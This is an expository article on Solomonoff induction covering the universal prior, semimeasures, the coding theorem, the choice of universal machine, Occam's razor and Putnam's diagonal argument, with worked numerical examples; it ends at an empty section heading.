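# Solomonoff induction: what it predicts, and why its averages of unbounded quantities diverge

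## Background: predicting sequences, computability and expected values

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. It takes every computer program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones, and combines their continuations into probabilities for the next symbol. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous in 1970 and 1971. The method's probabilities for the next symbol always exist and, if a computable process generates the sequence, they converge to the true ones. But if a computable quantity can grow without limit, its average under the same weights is infinite or undefined, whatever finite evidence has been observed.

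### Prediction as a weighted vote

Suppose an observer has seen the first few symbols of a sequence of 0s and 1s and wants a probability for each possible next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference either has this form or can be converted to it. For example, predicting whether the next raven will be black means predicting the next item in a series. A classification task also takes this form if the examples and their labels are listed in sequence, with the last label missing. Rathmanner and Hutter add that a model of past data matters for decisions only through its predictions, so a good predictor is enough.

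In this setting, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string, such that the probabilities of a string's two one-symbol extensions add up to the probability of the string. Bayesian prediction starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior weight for each, then updates the weights using the data.

Under hypothesis A, each symbol is the toss of a fair coin, and under hypothesis B, the source emits 1 every time. A has a prior weight of 0.8 and B has a prior weight of 0.2. Before any data, the probability that the first symbol is 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Suppose the first three symbols are 111. This string has probability 1/8 under A and 1 under B, so the products of weight and probability are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. Dividing each by their total, 0.3, gives new weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The probability that the fourth symbol is 1 is then 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6,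 or about 0.83. If the fourth symbol is 0, B's weight drops to zero permanently, and the probability that the next symbol is 1 becomes 1/2.

We can also calculate this prediction without updating the weights. If ξ(x) is the sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the string x, weighted by their initial weights, then the probability that 1 follows 111 is ξ(1111)/ξ(111). Here ξ(111) = 0.3 and ξ(1111) = 0.8/16 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the ratio is again 5/6. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out both forms for an infinite list of hypotheses, where they also agree. Solomonoff induction uses the ratio form.

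Bayes' rule does not supply the prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 or the list of hypotheses. If the source had emitted 0101010101, the first symbol would have ruled out B, and A would have kept giving a probability of one half forever, despite the obvious pattern. On what Sterkenburg describes as the establishment view among Bayesians, no prior is universal, because a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Solomonoff proposed extending the list as far as computation allows, with a hypothesis for every program.

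### Programs, universal machines and the halting problem

A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. The standard theoretical machine is the Turing machine. Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* describes it as a device with finitely many internal states and one or more unlimited tapes, divided into cells that each hold a symbol. At each step, the current state and the symbols under the reading heads determine what the machine writes, where the heads move and which state comes next. A Turing machine can emulate a computer of any known design. Most mathematicians accept the Church–Turing thesis that Turing machines can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can.

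A finite table describes each Turing machine, and a string of bits can encode the table. So a single machine, called a universal machine, can simulate any other by reading the encoded table and then following it. More exactly, for every machine F there is a fixed string r such that the universal machine, given r followed by p, outputs whatever F outputs when given p. The programs here are also self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. Gács pictures a machine that requests its input one bit at a time and, with no end marker, must compute from the bits already read whether the program is complete.

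Some programs never stop. For example, a program that searches for the first whole number with a certain property will run forever if no number has it. Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The complexity of finite objects*, point out that open-ended search is the only standard operation for building computable functions that can leave a function without a value.

It would be convenient to have a test that sorts the programs that stop from those that do not. This is the halting problem, and no program solves it. Number all the programs that take a whole number as input, and suppose that some program H always gives the right answer to the question whether program i stops on input i. Then anyone could write a program G that works as follows:

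- on input i, run H to find out whether program i stops on input i;
- if it does, run it and output its result plus 1;
- if it does not, output 0.

G stops on every input, and it appears on the list under some number g. On input g, G must therefore output its own output plus 1, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

Sterkenburg uses the same diagonal step to show that no program can list exactly those computable functions that have a value for every input. A predictor that ranges over all programs therefore has to include some that get stuck. Nobody can remove them all beforehand, because a program that will never produce more output looks just like one that is slow.

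### Computable and lower semicomputable functions

A function f is computable if some program, given x and a desired accuracy, returns a value within that accuracy of f(x) and stops. It is lower semicomputable if some program, given x, produces an endless series of estimates that never decrease and that converge to f(x). Because of the halting problem, some lower semicomputable functions are not computable, and for these no program can always determine how far the current estimate is below f(x).

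Let h(p) be 1 if program p halts and 0 if it does not. The function h is not computable, since computing it would solve the halting problem. But it is lower semicomputable, because we can start with an estimate of 0, run p, and raise the estimate to 1 if p halts. An estimate of 1 is final, but an estimate of 0 does not show that p will never halt, however long p has run.

Some functions can be approximated from one direction only. The function 1 − h(p), which is 1 for programs that run forever, is also uncomputable, but unlike h it is not lower semicomputable. If it were, we could decide whether p halts by running the rising estimates for h and 1 − h side by side until one of them passed one half. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, can be approximated only from above. The estimate falls whenever we find a shorter program for x, and at any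 stage an even shorter one may still be running.

The same thing happens with probabilities, such as the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is the tosses of a fair coin. A given program of length n comes up with probability 2^(-n), so one can run more and more programs for more and more steps and add 2^(-n) each time another one halts. The total rises towards the correct probability, but no program can determine when it is within a given distance of it.

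Gács shows that if the probabilities of all the outcomes are lower semicomputable and sum to exactly 1, they are computable. Once the rising estimates of these probabilities add up to more than 0.999, each is within 0.001 of its true value. This method requires knowing the total in advance, and programs that never finish make the total impossible to compute.

### Finite, infinite and undefined expectations

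Someone who has to set a price or choose an action usually needs an average as well as a probability for the next symbol. The expectation, or mean, of a quantity is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the quantity's value there. Gács gives the example of a non-profit casino that charges 1 dollar for a game and announces the probability of each outcome. The casino can afford any schedule of payoffs whose expectation under those probabilities is at most 1 dollar.

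With infinitely many outcomes, the expectation may be infinite or undefined. This depends on two totals, the sum of the positive terms and the sum of the negative terms with their minus signs removed. If both totals are finite, the expectation is finite and equals the first minus the second, and the terms can be added in any order. If only the first total is infinite, the expectation is positive infinity, and if only the second is infinite, it is negative infinity. If both are infinite, the expectation is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value.

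A quantity is unbounded if, for any fixed limit, some outcome exceeds it. An unbounded quantity can still have a finite mean. If a fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, the probability that this takes k tosses is 2^(-k), which gives one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. These probabilities sum to 1. A game that pays k dollars has no maximum payoff, but its mean payoff is 2 dollars, because the probabilities shrink much faster than the payoffs grow.

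The St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, uses the same coin and pays 2^k dollars. Now each term of the sum is 2^(-k) × 2^k = 1, so the mean is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The probabilities still sum to 1, and most payoffs are small: half of all games pay 2 dollars and three quarters pay no more than 4. The mean is infinite because of the tail, where rarer and rarer outcomes each add as much to the sum as the common ones do. If the bank can pay at most 2^20 dollars, a little over a million, the mean is only 21 dollars.

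A two-sided version is worse. Let the player win 2^k/k dollars when k is odd and lose 2^k/k dollars when k is even. The terms of the sum are now 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In that order they converge to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Suppose that someone instead takes one win followed by two losses:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Every term of the original still appears exactly once. But each win, combined with the loss right after it, leaves half of the win, so the series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half of the first answer, about 0.347. Other orders can give any number, or no limit at all. The wins alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so the expectation is undefined. Choosing the order of the tosses, however natural it seems, is an extra assumption, because a probability distribution assigns probabilities to outcomes without putting them in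 order.

Which of these cases holds depends on how fast the quantity grows compared with how fast the probabilities shrink. Under Solomonoff's weights, the probabilities shrink too slowly for any unbounded computable quantity, because very short programs can output very large numbers.

### Origin

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he attended the courses of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a probability theory on logic alone. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the question of extending sequences came up at the Dartmouth summer conference on artificial intelligence in 1956. The computer scientist John McCarthy had suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. As a counterexample, Solomonoff offered the problem of continuing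 a sequence from its opening segment. McCarthy answered that if a machine produced the segment and then carried on, its further output would surely count as a reasonable extrapolation.

In a report of November 1960, Solomonoff proposed assigning probability 2^(-n) to a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits. As Gács and Vitányi explain, the sum of these weights diverges. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so weights of 2^(-n) add up to 1 for each length and to infinity over all lengths. Solomonoff corrected this with an extra factor, slightly below 1, for every additional digit. The journal paper that followed, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), offers four models of prediction, one of which derives prior probabilities from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine output the sequence. According to its abstract,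 the paper presents few rigorous results.

Mathematicians in Moscow made the theory rigorous. Andrei Kolmogorov had independently thought of measuring complexity by shortest descriptions, and from 1968 he drew attention to Solomonoff's papers, which had gone largely unread. His student Levin wanted to build a framework for complexity and randomness, not to repair Solomonoff's work, and Gács and Vitányi report that he found Solomonoff's informal style difficult. In their survey, Zvonkin and Levin present Levin's theorem that one of the lower semicomputable assignments of probability is universal. For each other assignment in the class, the universal one is always at least some fixed positive fraction of it. No computable assignment is universal among the computable ones, and Zvonkin and Levin give this as one reason for admitting the wider class. They also remark that the universal assignment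 matches what people intuitively mean by "a priori probability", and that its uncomputability makes it a difficult foundation for statistics.

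## How the universal prior weights hypotheses by description length

Levin's universal prior, M, gives each string x the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when the bits of its program are chosen by repeated tosses of a fair coin. A short program is more likely than a long one to come up by chance, so a string with a short program has a relatively high probability.

### Random input to a universal machine

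In this experiment, the machine reads its input one bit at a time, prints its output one symbol at a time, and can never erase a symbol. Such a machine is called monotone. It does not have to stop, because its output may be infinite. If the output begins with x, the bits the machine has read when it prints the last symbol of x are a minimal program for x.

A given string p, with a length of |p| bits, comes up with probability 2^(-|p|). So

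M(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all minimal programs p for x.

Including only minimal programs avoids counting the same tosses twice. If the input 10 is enough to make the machine print x, then 100 and 101 also produce x. But every series of tosses that begins with 100 or 101 also begins with 10, so the 1/4 probability of 10 already includes both.

The weights must sum to at most 1, and the Kraft inequality guarantees this for any set of bit strings in which no string is the beginning of another. An endless series of coin tosses can be read as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, so 1, 0, 1, … becomes 0.101…. The series that begin with 0 fill the interval from 0 to 1/2, those that begin with 10 fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, and in general those that begin with a string p fill an interval of length 2^(-|p|). Two of these intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other.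 The intervals for the whole set therefore don't overlap, and because they all lie between 0 and 1, their lengths sum to at most 1.

The minimal programs for x meet this condition, because a machine that has read only part of one has not yet printed all of x. Solomonoff's 1960 weights did not meet it, because the intervals for strings such as 0, 00 and 000 overlapped.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) point out in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that M is lower semicomputable. A program can approximate M(x) from below by adding the weight of each minimal program for x as it finds one. The probability that a machine halts can be approximated from below in the same way.

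Random input also allows hypotheses that involve chance. One program makes the machine copy the rest of its input to the output. If the input consists of fair coin tosses, so does the output, and the program represents the hypothesis of a fair coin. Another program makes the machine read the rest of its input in pairs, printing 0 for 00 and 1 for any other pair. It represents a source that emits 1 three quarters of the time.

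### A machine with four programs

Suppose a machine accepts only four programs and prints nothing until it has read a complete one. The last four columns of the table give the weight each program adds to M for the strings 0, 01, 010 and 011.

| Program | Output | Weight | 0 | 01 | 010 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000… | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
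| 110 | 0111… | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 01, then stops | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | M(0) = 1 | M(01) = 1/2 | M(010) = 1/4 | M(011) = 1/8 |

All four outputs begin with 0, so M(0) = 1. Three of them begin with 01, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Only program 10 prints 010, and only program 110 prints 011.

Predictions are ratios of these numbers. After 0, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(01)/M(0) = 1/2. After 01, it is M(011)/M(01) = 1/4, while the probability of a 0 is M(010)/M(01) = 1/2. These add up to only 3/4 because program 111, which accounts for the other quarter, has stopped. After 010, program 10 is the only one left, and it predicts a 1 with certainty.

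Programs 10 and 110 both fit the data 01. Program 10 is one bit shorter, so it starts with twice the weight of 110. The ratio is the same after the observation because both programs assigned 01 a probability of 1. When programs are deterministic, evidence can only eliminate those that fail to match it, and the relative weights of the rest still depend only on their lengths.

This machine is not universal. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and because of the halting problem nobody can write out the full table.

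### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

We built the weighted sum ξ from two hypotheses, a fair coin and a source that always emits 1. We defined M from random bits, but we can also write it as a weighted sum over hypotheses.

Number the monotone machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and let cᵢ be the code that makes the universal machine simulate Tᵢ, where no code is the beginning of another. Every program that produces output then consists of one of these codes followed by an input for the corresponding machine. Random tosses spell out cᵢ with probability 2^(-|cᵢ|), and from then on the universal machine does exactly what Tᵢ does with random input. Wood and colleagues therefore split the sum for M by code:

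M(x) = the sum over i of 2^(-|cᵢ|) × νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, given random input, prints something that begins with x. By the Kraft inequality, the weights 2^(-|cᵢ|) sum to at most 1.

Each νᵢ is lower semicomputable. It is also a semimeasure, meaning that the two one-symbol extensions of a string may together have less probability than the string itself. Levin proved the converse, that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. The machine computes rising estimates of the desired probability of each string x, and each time the estimate goes up, it sets aside more input strings as programs for x. So the hypotheses in the sum are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

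We could also start from the list and choose the weights ourselves. A sum of this form is a universal mixture if its weights are all positive, are lower semicomputable, and sum to at most 1. One choice is 2^(-K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number i. Another is 1/(i(i+1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and depends only on a hypothesis's position in the list.

Researchers had long known that M and a universal mixture agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors, except on the empty string. M always gives the empty string probability 1, while a mixture gives it less because some of its semimeasures do.

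The rewriting of M above is half of the proof. The other half starts from any universal mixture and splits each weight into powers of one half. For example, a weight of 3/8 is 1/4 + 1/8, so that hypothesis gets two codes, one of 2 bits and one of 3 bits. Because the weights sum to at most 1, all the codes fit in the interval from 0 to 1, even if the requests for them arrive one at a time. This is the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, a converse of the Kraft inequality. A machine that reads a code from its random input and then runs the corresponding Tᵢ selects this hypothesis with probability 3/8, as the mixture requires.

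Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, found and closed a gap in this step. Many machines produce the same semimeasure, so a list that covers all the semimeasures may leave out some machines, and the new machine might then not be universal. Sterkenburg proves that an existing universal machine always produces the right semimeasure for at least one place on the list. Putting that machine there makes the new machine universal, because the new machine can run everything the inserted one can.

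### Dominance

The mixture form gives a one-line proof of the most important property of M. All the terms in the sum are zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For the semimeasure ν that Tⱼ produces,

M(x) ≥ 2^(-|cⱼ|) × ν(x) for every string x.

The universal prior dominates each hypothesis ν in its class, meaning that it assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν assigns. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, this fraction is 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν.

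The fraction depends on the hypothesis but not on the string. Suppose the code for the fair coin is 20 bits long. The coin gives any particular series of 1,000 tosses a probability of 2^(-1000), and M gives it at least 2^(-1020), which is about a million times smaller. The factor is the same for a series of a million tosses. Not knowing in advance that the source was a fair coin therefore adds at most 20 bits to the code length of the data, however long the series is.

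Wood and colleagues say the proofs that the predictions converge to the true probabilities require only dominance, and they show that some dominant semimeasures are not universal mixtures. Such a semimeasure can be built from any dominant semimeasure by setting the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the first symbol to one half each and halving the probability of every longer string. The result still dominates every semimeasure in the class, with fractions half as large. But it has no missing probability at the first symbol, while every universal mixture has some at every step.

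### Whole numbers and the coding theorem

M is a prior for sequences, where a longer string can continue a shorter one. The discrete universal distribution m is a prior for single finite objects, such as whole numbers, which do not continue one another. Sterkenburg traces m to Levin and Gács in 1974 and, independently, Gregory Chaitin in 1975. If a universal machine with self-delimiting programs is fed random bits, m(n) is the probability that it outputs the number n and stops. This probability is the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p that output n and stop. By the Kraft inequality, the values of m(n) for all n sum to at most 1.

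The shortest program for n has length K(n) and contributes 2^(-K(n)), so m(n) is at least that large. The coding theorem is that the longer programs for n multiply this by at most a constant:

2^(-K(n)) ≤ m(n) ≤ C × 2^(-K(n)),

where C is the same for every n. The right-hand inequality is not obvious. A number might have no short program but an enormous number of long ones. For example, 2^50 programs of 150 bits each would together contribute 2^(-100). By the theorem, such a number must then also have a single program of about 100 bits, give or take a constant.

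We can construct this program by running the rising estimates of m for all numbers in parallel. Each time the estimate for some n exceeds a higher power of one half than before, say 2^(-k), we reserve a code of k + 1 bits for n. The weights of the codes for n are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the highest power that the estimate ever exceeds, so they add up to no more than m(n). Over all numbers, they add up to no more than 1, so by the Kraft–Chaitin theorem we can assign all the codes. The shortest code for n is at most 2 bits longer than the logarithm to base 2 of 1/m(n). A universal machine can simulate the machine that reads these codes with a fixed number of extra bits. This construction derives K from universal probability, a step that *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* also takes in its review of the classical theory.

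The match is weaker for sequences. Sterkenburg notes that M(x) can differ by more than a constant factor from 2^(-k), where k is the length of the shortest minimal program for x. So the shortest description alone does not determine M(x), even up to a constant factor.

The values of m fall very unevenly. Gács gives an upper limit on complexity: a string of L bits has a program of at most L + 2 log L + c bits, which spells out the string and marks where it ends. Most strings of that length have no program much shorter than this, but some huge numbers have tiny programs. A program can output 2^(2^k) using only k and a fixed set of instructions. The probability of 2^(2^k) is therefore at least a constant fraction of the probability of k, with the same constant for every k. For k = 10, the output is 2^1024, which has 309 decimal digits.

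### The choice of universal machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and K, m and M all depend on which one we use. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can change K. In Gács's version, for any universal machine U and any other machine F, there is a constant c such that no object's complexity on U exceeds its complexity on F by more than c. A fixed string makes U simulate F, so putting that string in front of the object's shortest program on F gives a program for the object on U, and c is the length of the string. If F is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. Likewise, dominance keeps the two machines' versions of M within constant factors of each other.

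But the constant can be as large as we like. Let x be a record of a million coin tosses, which on an ordinary universal machine U almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. Build another machine, V, as follows:

- if the first bit is 0, V prints x and stops;
- if the first bit is 1, V runs U on the rest of the input.

V is universal, since it can run any program for U with one extra bit added. On V, the complexity of x is 1 bit, and V's version of M gives x a probability of at least one half before any data arrive.

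Sterkenburg points out that the strength of the theorem depends on whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we choose two machines and then examine ever longer strings, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero, because a fixed constant is divided by a growing length. If the string comes first and we then choose the machines, the difference can be anything. The same applies to the ratio of the probabilities that two versions of M give to a string. Someone with a fixed, finite body of evidence is in the second situation, where the data come first.

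For every pair of versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge, according to Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter. This contradicts his earlier paper. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) said that any two versions converge to the same probability values as the data grow. The later statement is the one to rely on, because the ratio of the two versions' probabilities can keep rising and falling within constant bounds. Whenever the ratio changes, the two versions have made different predictions for the next symbol. If a computable process generates the data, however, their predictions converge with probability 1.

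Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective choice of machine, because he wanted to give Carnap's logical probability a computational form and a free choice looked like a serious flaw. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff, in his later writings, accepted the choice as an unavoidable, subjective part of the prior information. Carnap had similarly moved from a single preferred confirmation function in 1950 to a range of them in 1952. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a version of algorithmic probability that does not depend on the machine, but concluded that no approach of this kind could remove the dependence completely.

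Neth (2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*) argues that the usual defences also conflict. Defenders appeal to long-run convergence when critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and to computable approximations when critics object that M can't be computed. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as M, so anyone who uses one can no longer appeal to convergence to answer the first objection.

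### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior follows both Occam and the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who advised against discarding any theory consistent with the observations. M includes every program that fits, as Epicurus recommended, and each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, which is a milder form of Occam's advice. They think Solomonoff's approach arguably solved the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the razor the key concept for defining and solving induction problems.

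On any one machine, M favours short programs. Whether this preference is a good guide to the truth is a separate question. Sterkenburg reconstructed an argument that it is, based on the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The argument starts from the premise that Solomonoff's predictors prefer sequences with short descriptions. The second premise is that these predictors are reliable in essentially every case, because their probabilities converge to the true ones whenever the source is lower semicomputable. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to reliable prediction.

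Sterkenburg's objection uses the theorem that M and the universal mixtures are the same priors. A universal mixture is a Bayesian predictor that assumes a lower semicomputable source, because it gives positive weight to those sources and no others. The argument then says only that predictors that assume a lower semicomputable source are reliable if the source is lower semicomputable. That is true, but the same holds for Bayesian predictors in general, whether or not they favor simple hypotheses. If the true source is on any countable list of hypotheses with positive weights, the total expected error is at most log(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source.

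For example, suppose a mixture lists all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with a hundred very convoluted ones at the front, and gives them the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. This mixture predicts as reliably in the long run as any other universal mixture. By the same theorem, it is also the description-length prior of some universal machine, on which the convoluted hypotheses have the short codes.

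Any prior on an infinite list of hypotheses must give them weights that eventually shrink, because infinitely many positive numbers that sum to at most 1 cannot all stay above a fixed positive level. Hypotheses far enough down the list are therefore both hard to specify and improbable. This holds even for priors that nobody would describe as favouring simplicity, so it does not show that the universal prior favours it.

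Sterkenburg (2015) challenges the connection with description length more directly. Shorter programs get more weight because the input comes from a fair coin. Suppose we instead use a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 0.9. The program 111 then has a weight of 0.001, while a program of seven 0s has a weight of about 0.48, despite being more than twice as long. Sterkenburg proves that, taken over all universal machines, the biased coin produces the same class of priors as the fair coin. The same is true of any computable source of input bits, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability. This result also undermines Solomonoff's other motivation for the prior, that inputs of equal length deserve equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one to another.

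The same paper answers Hutter's argument that the weights 2^(-K(i)) are the best for a universal mixture. The list of semimeasures includes the mixture with these weights as one of its entries. Whatever weight this entry has, we can redistribute it among the entry's components in proportion to 2^(-K(i)). The prior as a whole stays the same, but every hypothesis now has at least a fixed fraction of the weight Hutter recommended. This works for every universal mixture, so the recommendation does not single any of them out.

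These results leave description length only one role, which is to limit the predictor's error on a given machine. The shorter a hypothesis's code, the less error the predictor can make before it predicts as well as that hypothesis, so a short code for the true source guarantees fast learning. But this helps only if the true source has a short code on the machine we chose, and the theory gives us no reason to expect that. Sterkenburg allows that someone might find an independent argument for a most natural machine. Without such an argument, he argues, advice to favour simplicity is empty, because every predictor favours simplicity under some method of description.

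## Why the next-symbol probabilities are defined, and where probability goes missing

To predict the next symbol, Solomonoff induction divides one value of the universal prior by another. After the string x, the probability that the next symbol is a is

M(a | x) = M(xa)/M(x),

where xa is the string x followed by a.

### The ratio always exists

The fraction always has a value because its denominator, M(x), is never zero on a universal machine. For any finite string x, some program contains x as a literal list of symbols and prints it. If that program is 500 bits long, M(x) is at least 2^(-500), which is positive. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give this as the reason the fraction is well-defined for every finite string.

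The ratio also lies between 0 and 1. The machine never erases a symbol, so any coin tosses that make it print xa also make it print x. M(xa) is therefore at most M(x).

If a machine is not universal, its next-symbol probabilities can be undefined. For example, all outputs of the machine with four programs begin with 0, so M(1) = 0, and the prediction after a first symbol of 1 would be 0/0. A single hypothesis's prediction can be undefined for the same reason, but Sterkenburg notes that the hypothesis then drops out of the mixture. In the universal mixture, some hypotheses always remain.

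### Where the missing probability comes from

After 01, the four-program machine's predictions for 0 and 1 were 1/2 and 1/4, and the missing quarter came from program 111. In general, the missing probability at x is

L(x) = M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1).

L(x) is the probability that random input makes the machine print x and then nothing more. Here L(01) = 1/8, a quarter of M(01).

Probability is lost whenever a program's output is finite, whether the program halts or runs forever without printing anything more. Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2017) state that a procedure gives an ordinary computable probability measure if it produces infinite output with probability 1, and a semimeasure if that probability is lower.

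If we count finite outputs as possible outcomes, the probabilities add up to 1 again. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences together. In this distribution, the finite sequence x has probability L(x). For the four-program machine, the finite sequence 01 has probability 1/8, and the infinite sequences 000…, 0101… and 0111… have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, for a total of 1.

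### Why stalled programs stay in the mixture

To exclude programs that stall, we can define a mixture that counts only the inputs that keep the machine printing forever. Leike and Hutter call this the measure mixture. On the four-program machine, it leaves out program 111, so the string 01 gets 3/8 instead of 1/2, and the total is 7/8. Dividing each value by 7/8 gives an ordinary probability distribution.

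But because of the halting problem, no algorithm can carry out this removal. Wyeth and Hutter point out that anyone approximating the universal mixture from below has to list all the hypotheses, including the defective ones.

Leike and Hutter prove that removing the stalled programs makes the prior even harder to compute. For some universal machines, no program can produce guesses that converge to the values of the measure mixture. They prove this by building a machine whose measure mixture contains the answers to a question harder than the halting problem, such as whether program n stops on every whole-number input.

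The program pₙ prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on input 0, input 1 and so on in order, printing another 0 each time a run stops. The output of pₙ is infinite exactly when program n stops on every input. The new machine gives pₙ a code of n + 2 bits. It also runs every program of an ordinary universal machine in two versions, one of which swaps the 0s and 1s in the output.

The paired programs contribute equally to the measure mixture's values for two strings, n + 1 ones followed by a zero and n + 1 zeros followed by a one. The values therefore differ only if pₙ counts, in which case the first is larger by 2^(-(n+2)). A program whose guesses converged to these values could also produce guesses that converged to the right answer about program n, for every n, which computability theory shows is impossible.

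### Defined but not computable

With the stalled programs left in, M is lower semicomputable, so we can approximate M(x) from below. This doesn't work for the predictions, each of which is a ratio, because our estimates of the numerator and the denominator both rise.

Suppose someone runs the four programs without knowing what they print, and wants the probability that 1 follows 01. Program 10 is the first to print 01, and it continues with a 0. The estimates of M(011) and M(01) are then 0 and 1/4, so their ratio is 0. Next, program 110 prints 011, which raises the estimates to 1/8 and 3/8 and the ratio to 1/3. Then program 111 prints 01, and the ratio falls to 1/4. This is the correct value, but on a universal machine there are always more programs to come, and the ratio could still rise or fall.

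A function like this is limit computable. Some program produces an endless series of guesses that converge to the right value, but the guesses can rise or fall, and no program can always determine how close they are. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime" algorithm, which we can interrupt at any point for a preliminary answer. They prove that the predictions M(a | x) are limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

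An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that a better approximation scheme will not help. His target was Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, describes the two conditions that Putnam set for a universal method of induction. It should eventually detect any computable pattern, and it should be computable itself. No method can do both. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence one symbol at a time:

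- compute the predictor's probability that the next symbol is 1;
- if it is greater than one half, write 0;
- otherwise, write 1.

The predictor is computable, so the sequence is too. But the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is 1 after k ones in n symbols. Before any data this is 1/2, so we write 1. It is then 2/3, so we write 0. It returns to 1/2, so we write 1, and then rises to 3/5, so we write 0. The sequence continues 101010…, a simple alternation that Laplace's rule never learns.

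Putnam's argument shows that no single computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Each of these sequences may still be easy for some computable predictor to learn, as 101010… is. The argument does not rule out an uncomputable predictor that learns them all. M learns them all, so its predictions cannot be computable.

Leike and Hutter also conclude, from dominance, that M's predictions are not computable. If they were, we could compute Putnam's sequence against M, and M would give its first t symbols a probability of at most 2^(-t). But a computable sequence has its own program, so M must give every opening segment at least some fixed positive probability. If this is 2^(-20), the contradiction appears by the 21st symbol.

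Putnam thought scientists escape the problem by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that Putnam described a general architecture for induction, not a specific method. Once we specify how the hypotheses arise, the method is in the same position as a Bayesian predictor.

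Another response is to lower the standard of computability until a universal predictor meets it. M is lower semicomputable and is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture, but a predictor uses M's ratios, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that these are not lower semicomputable. Suppose we could compute rising estimates that converge to M's probability for a 1. We could then search for a number t such that, after t ones, an estimate passes one half, write those t ones followed by a 0, and repeat the search from there. Each search succeeds, because M's probability for a 1 would converge to 1 if the ones continued forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives a 1 probability above one half just before every 0, which contradicts the fact that M's predictions converge to the correct symbols on every computable sequence.

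Sterkenburg adds that allowing all limit-computable predictors doesn't help either, since Putnam's construction also works at that level and at every higher one. In practice, anyone who needs a prediction must stop the approximation at some point. If they use a computable rule to decide when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

The conflict also arises outside sequences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences that include arithmetic give probabilities that no arithmetical formula can define, and therefore no program can compute.

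### What the missing probability might mean

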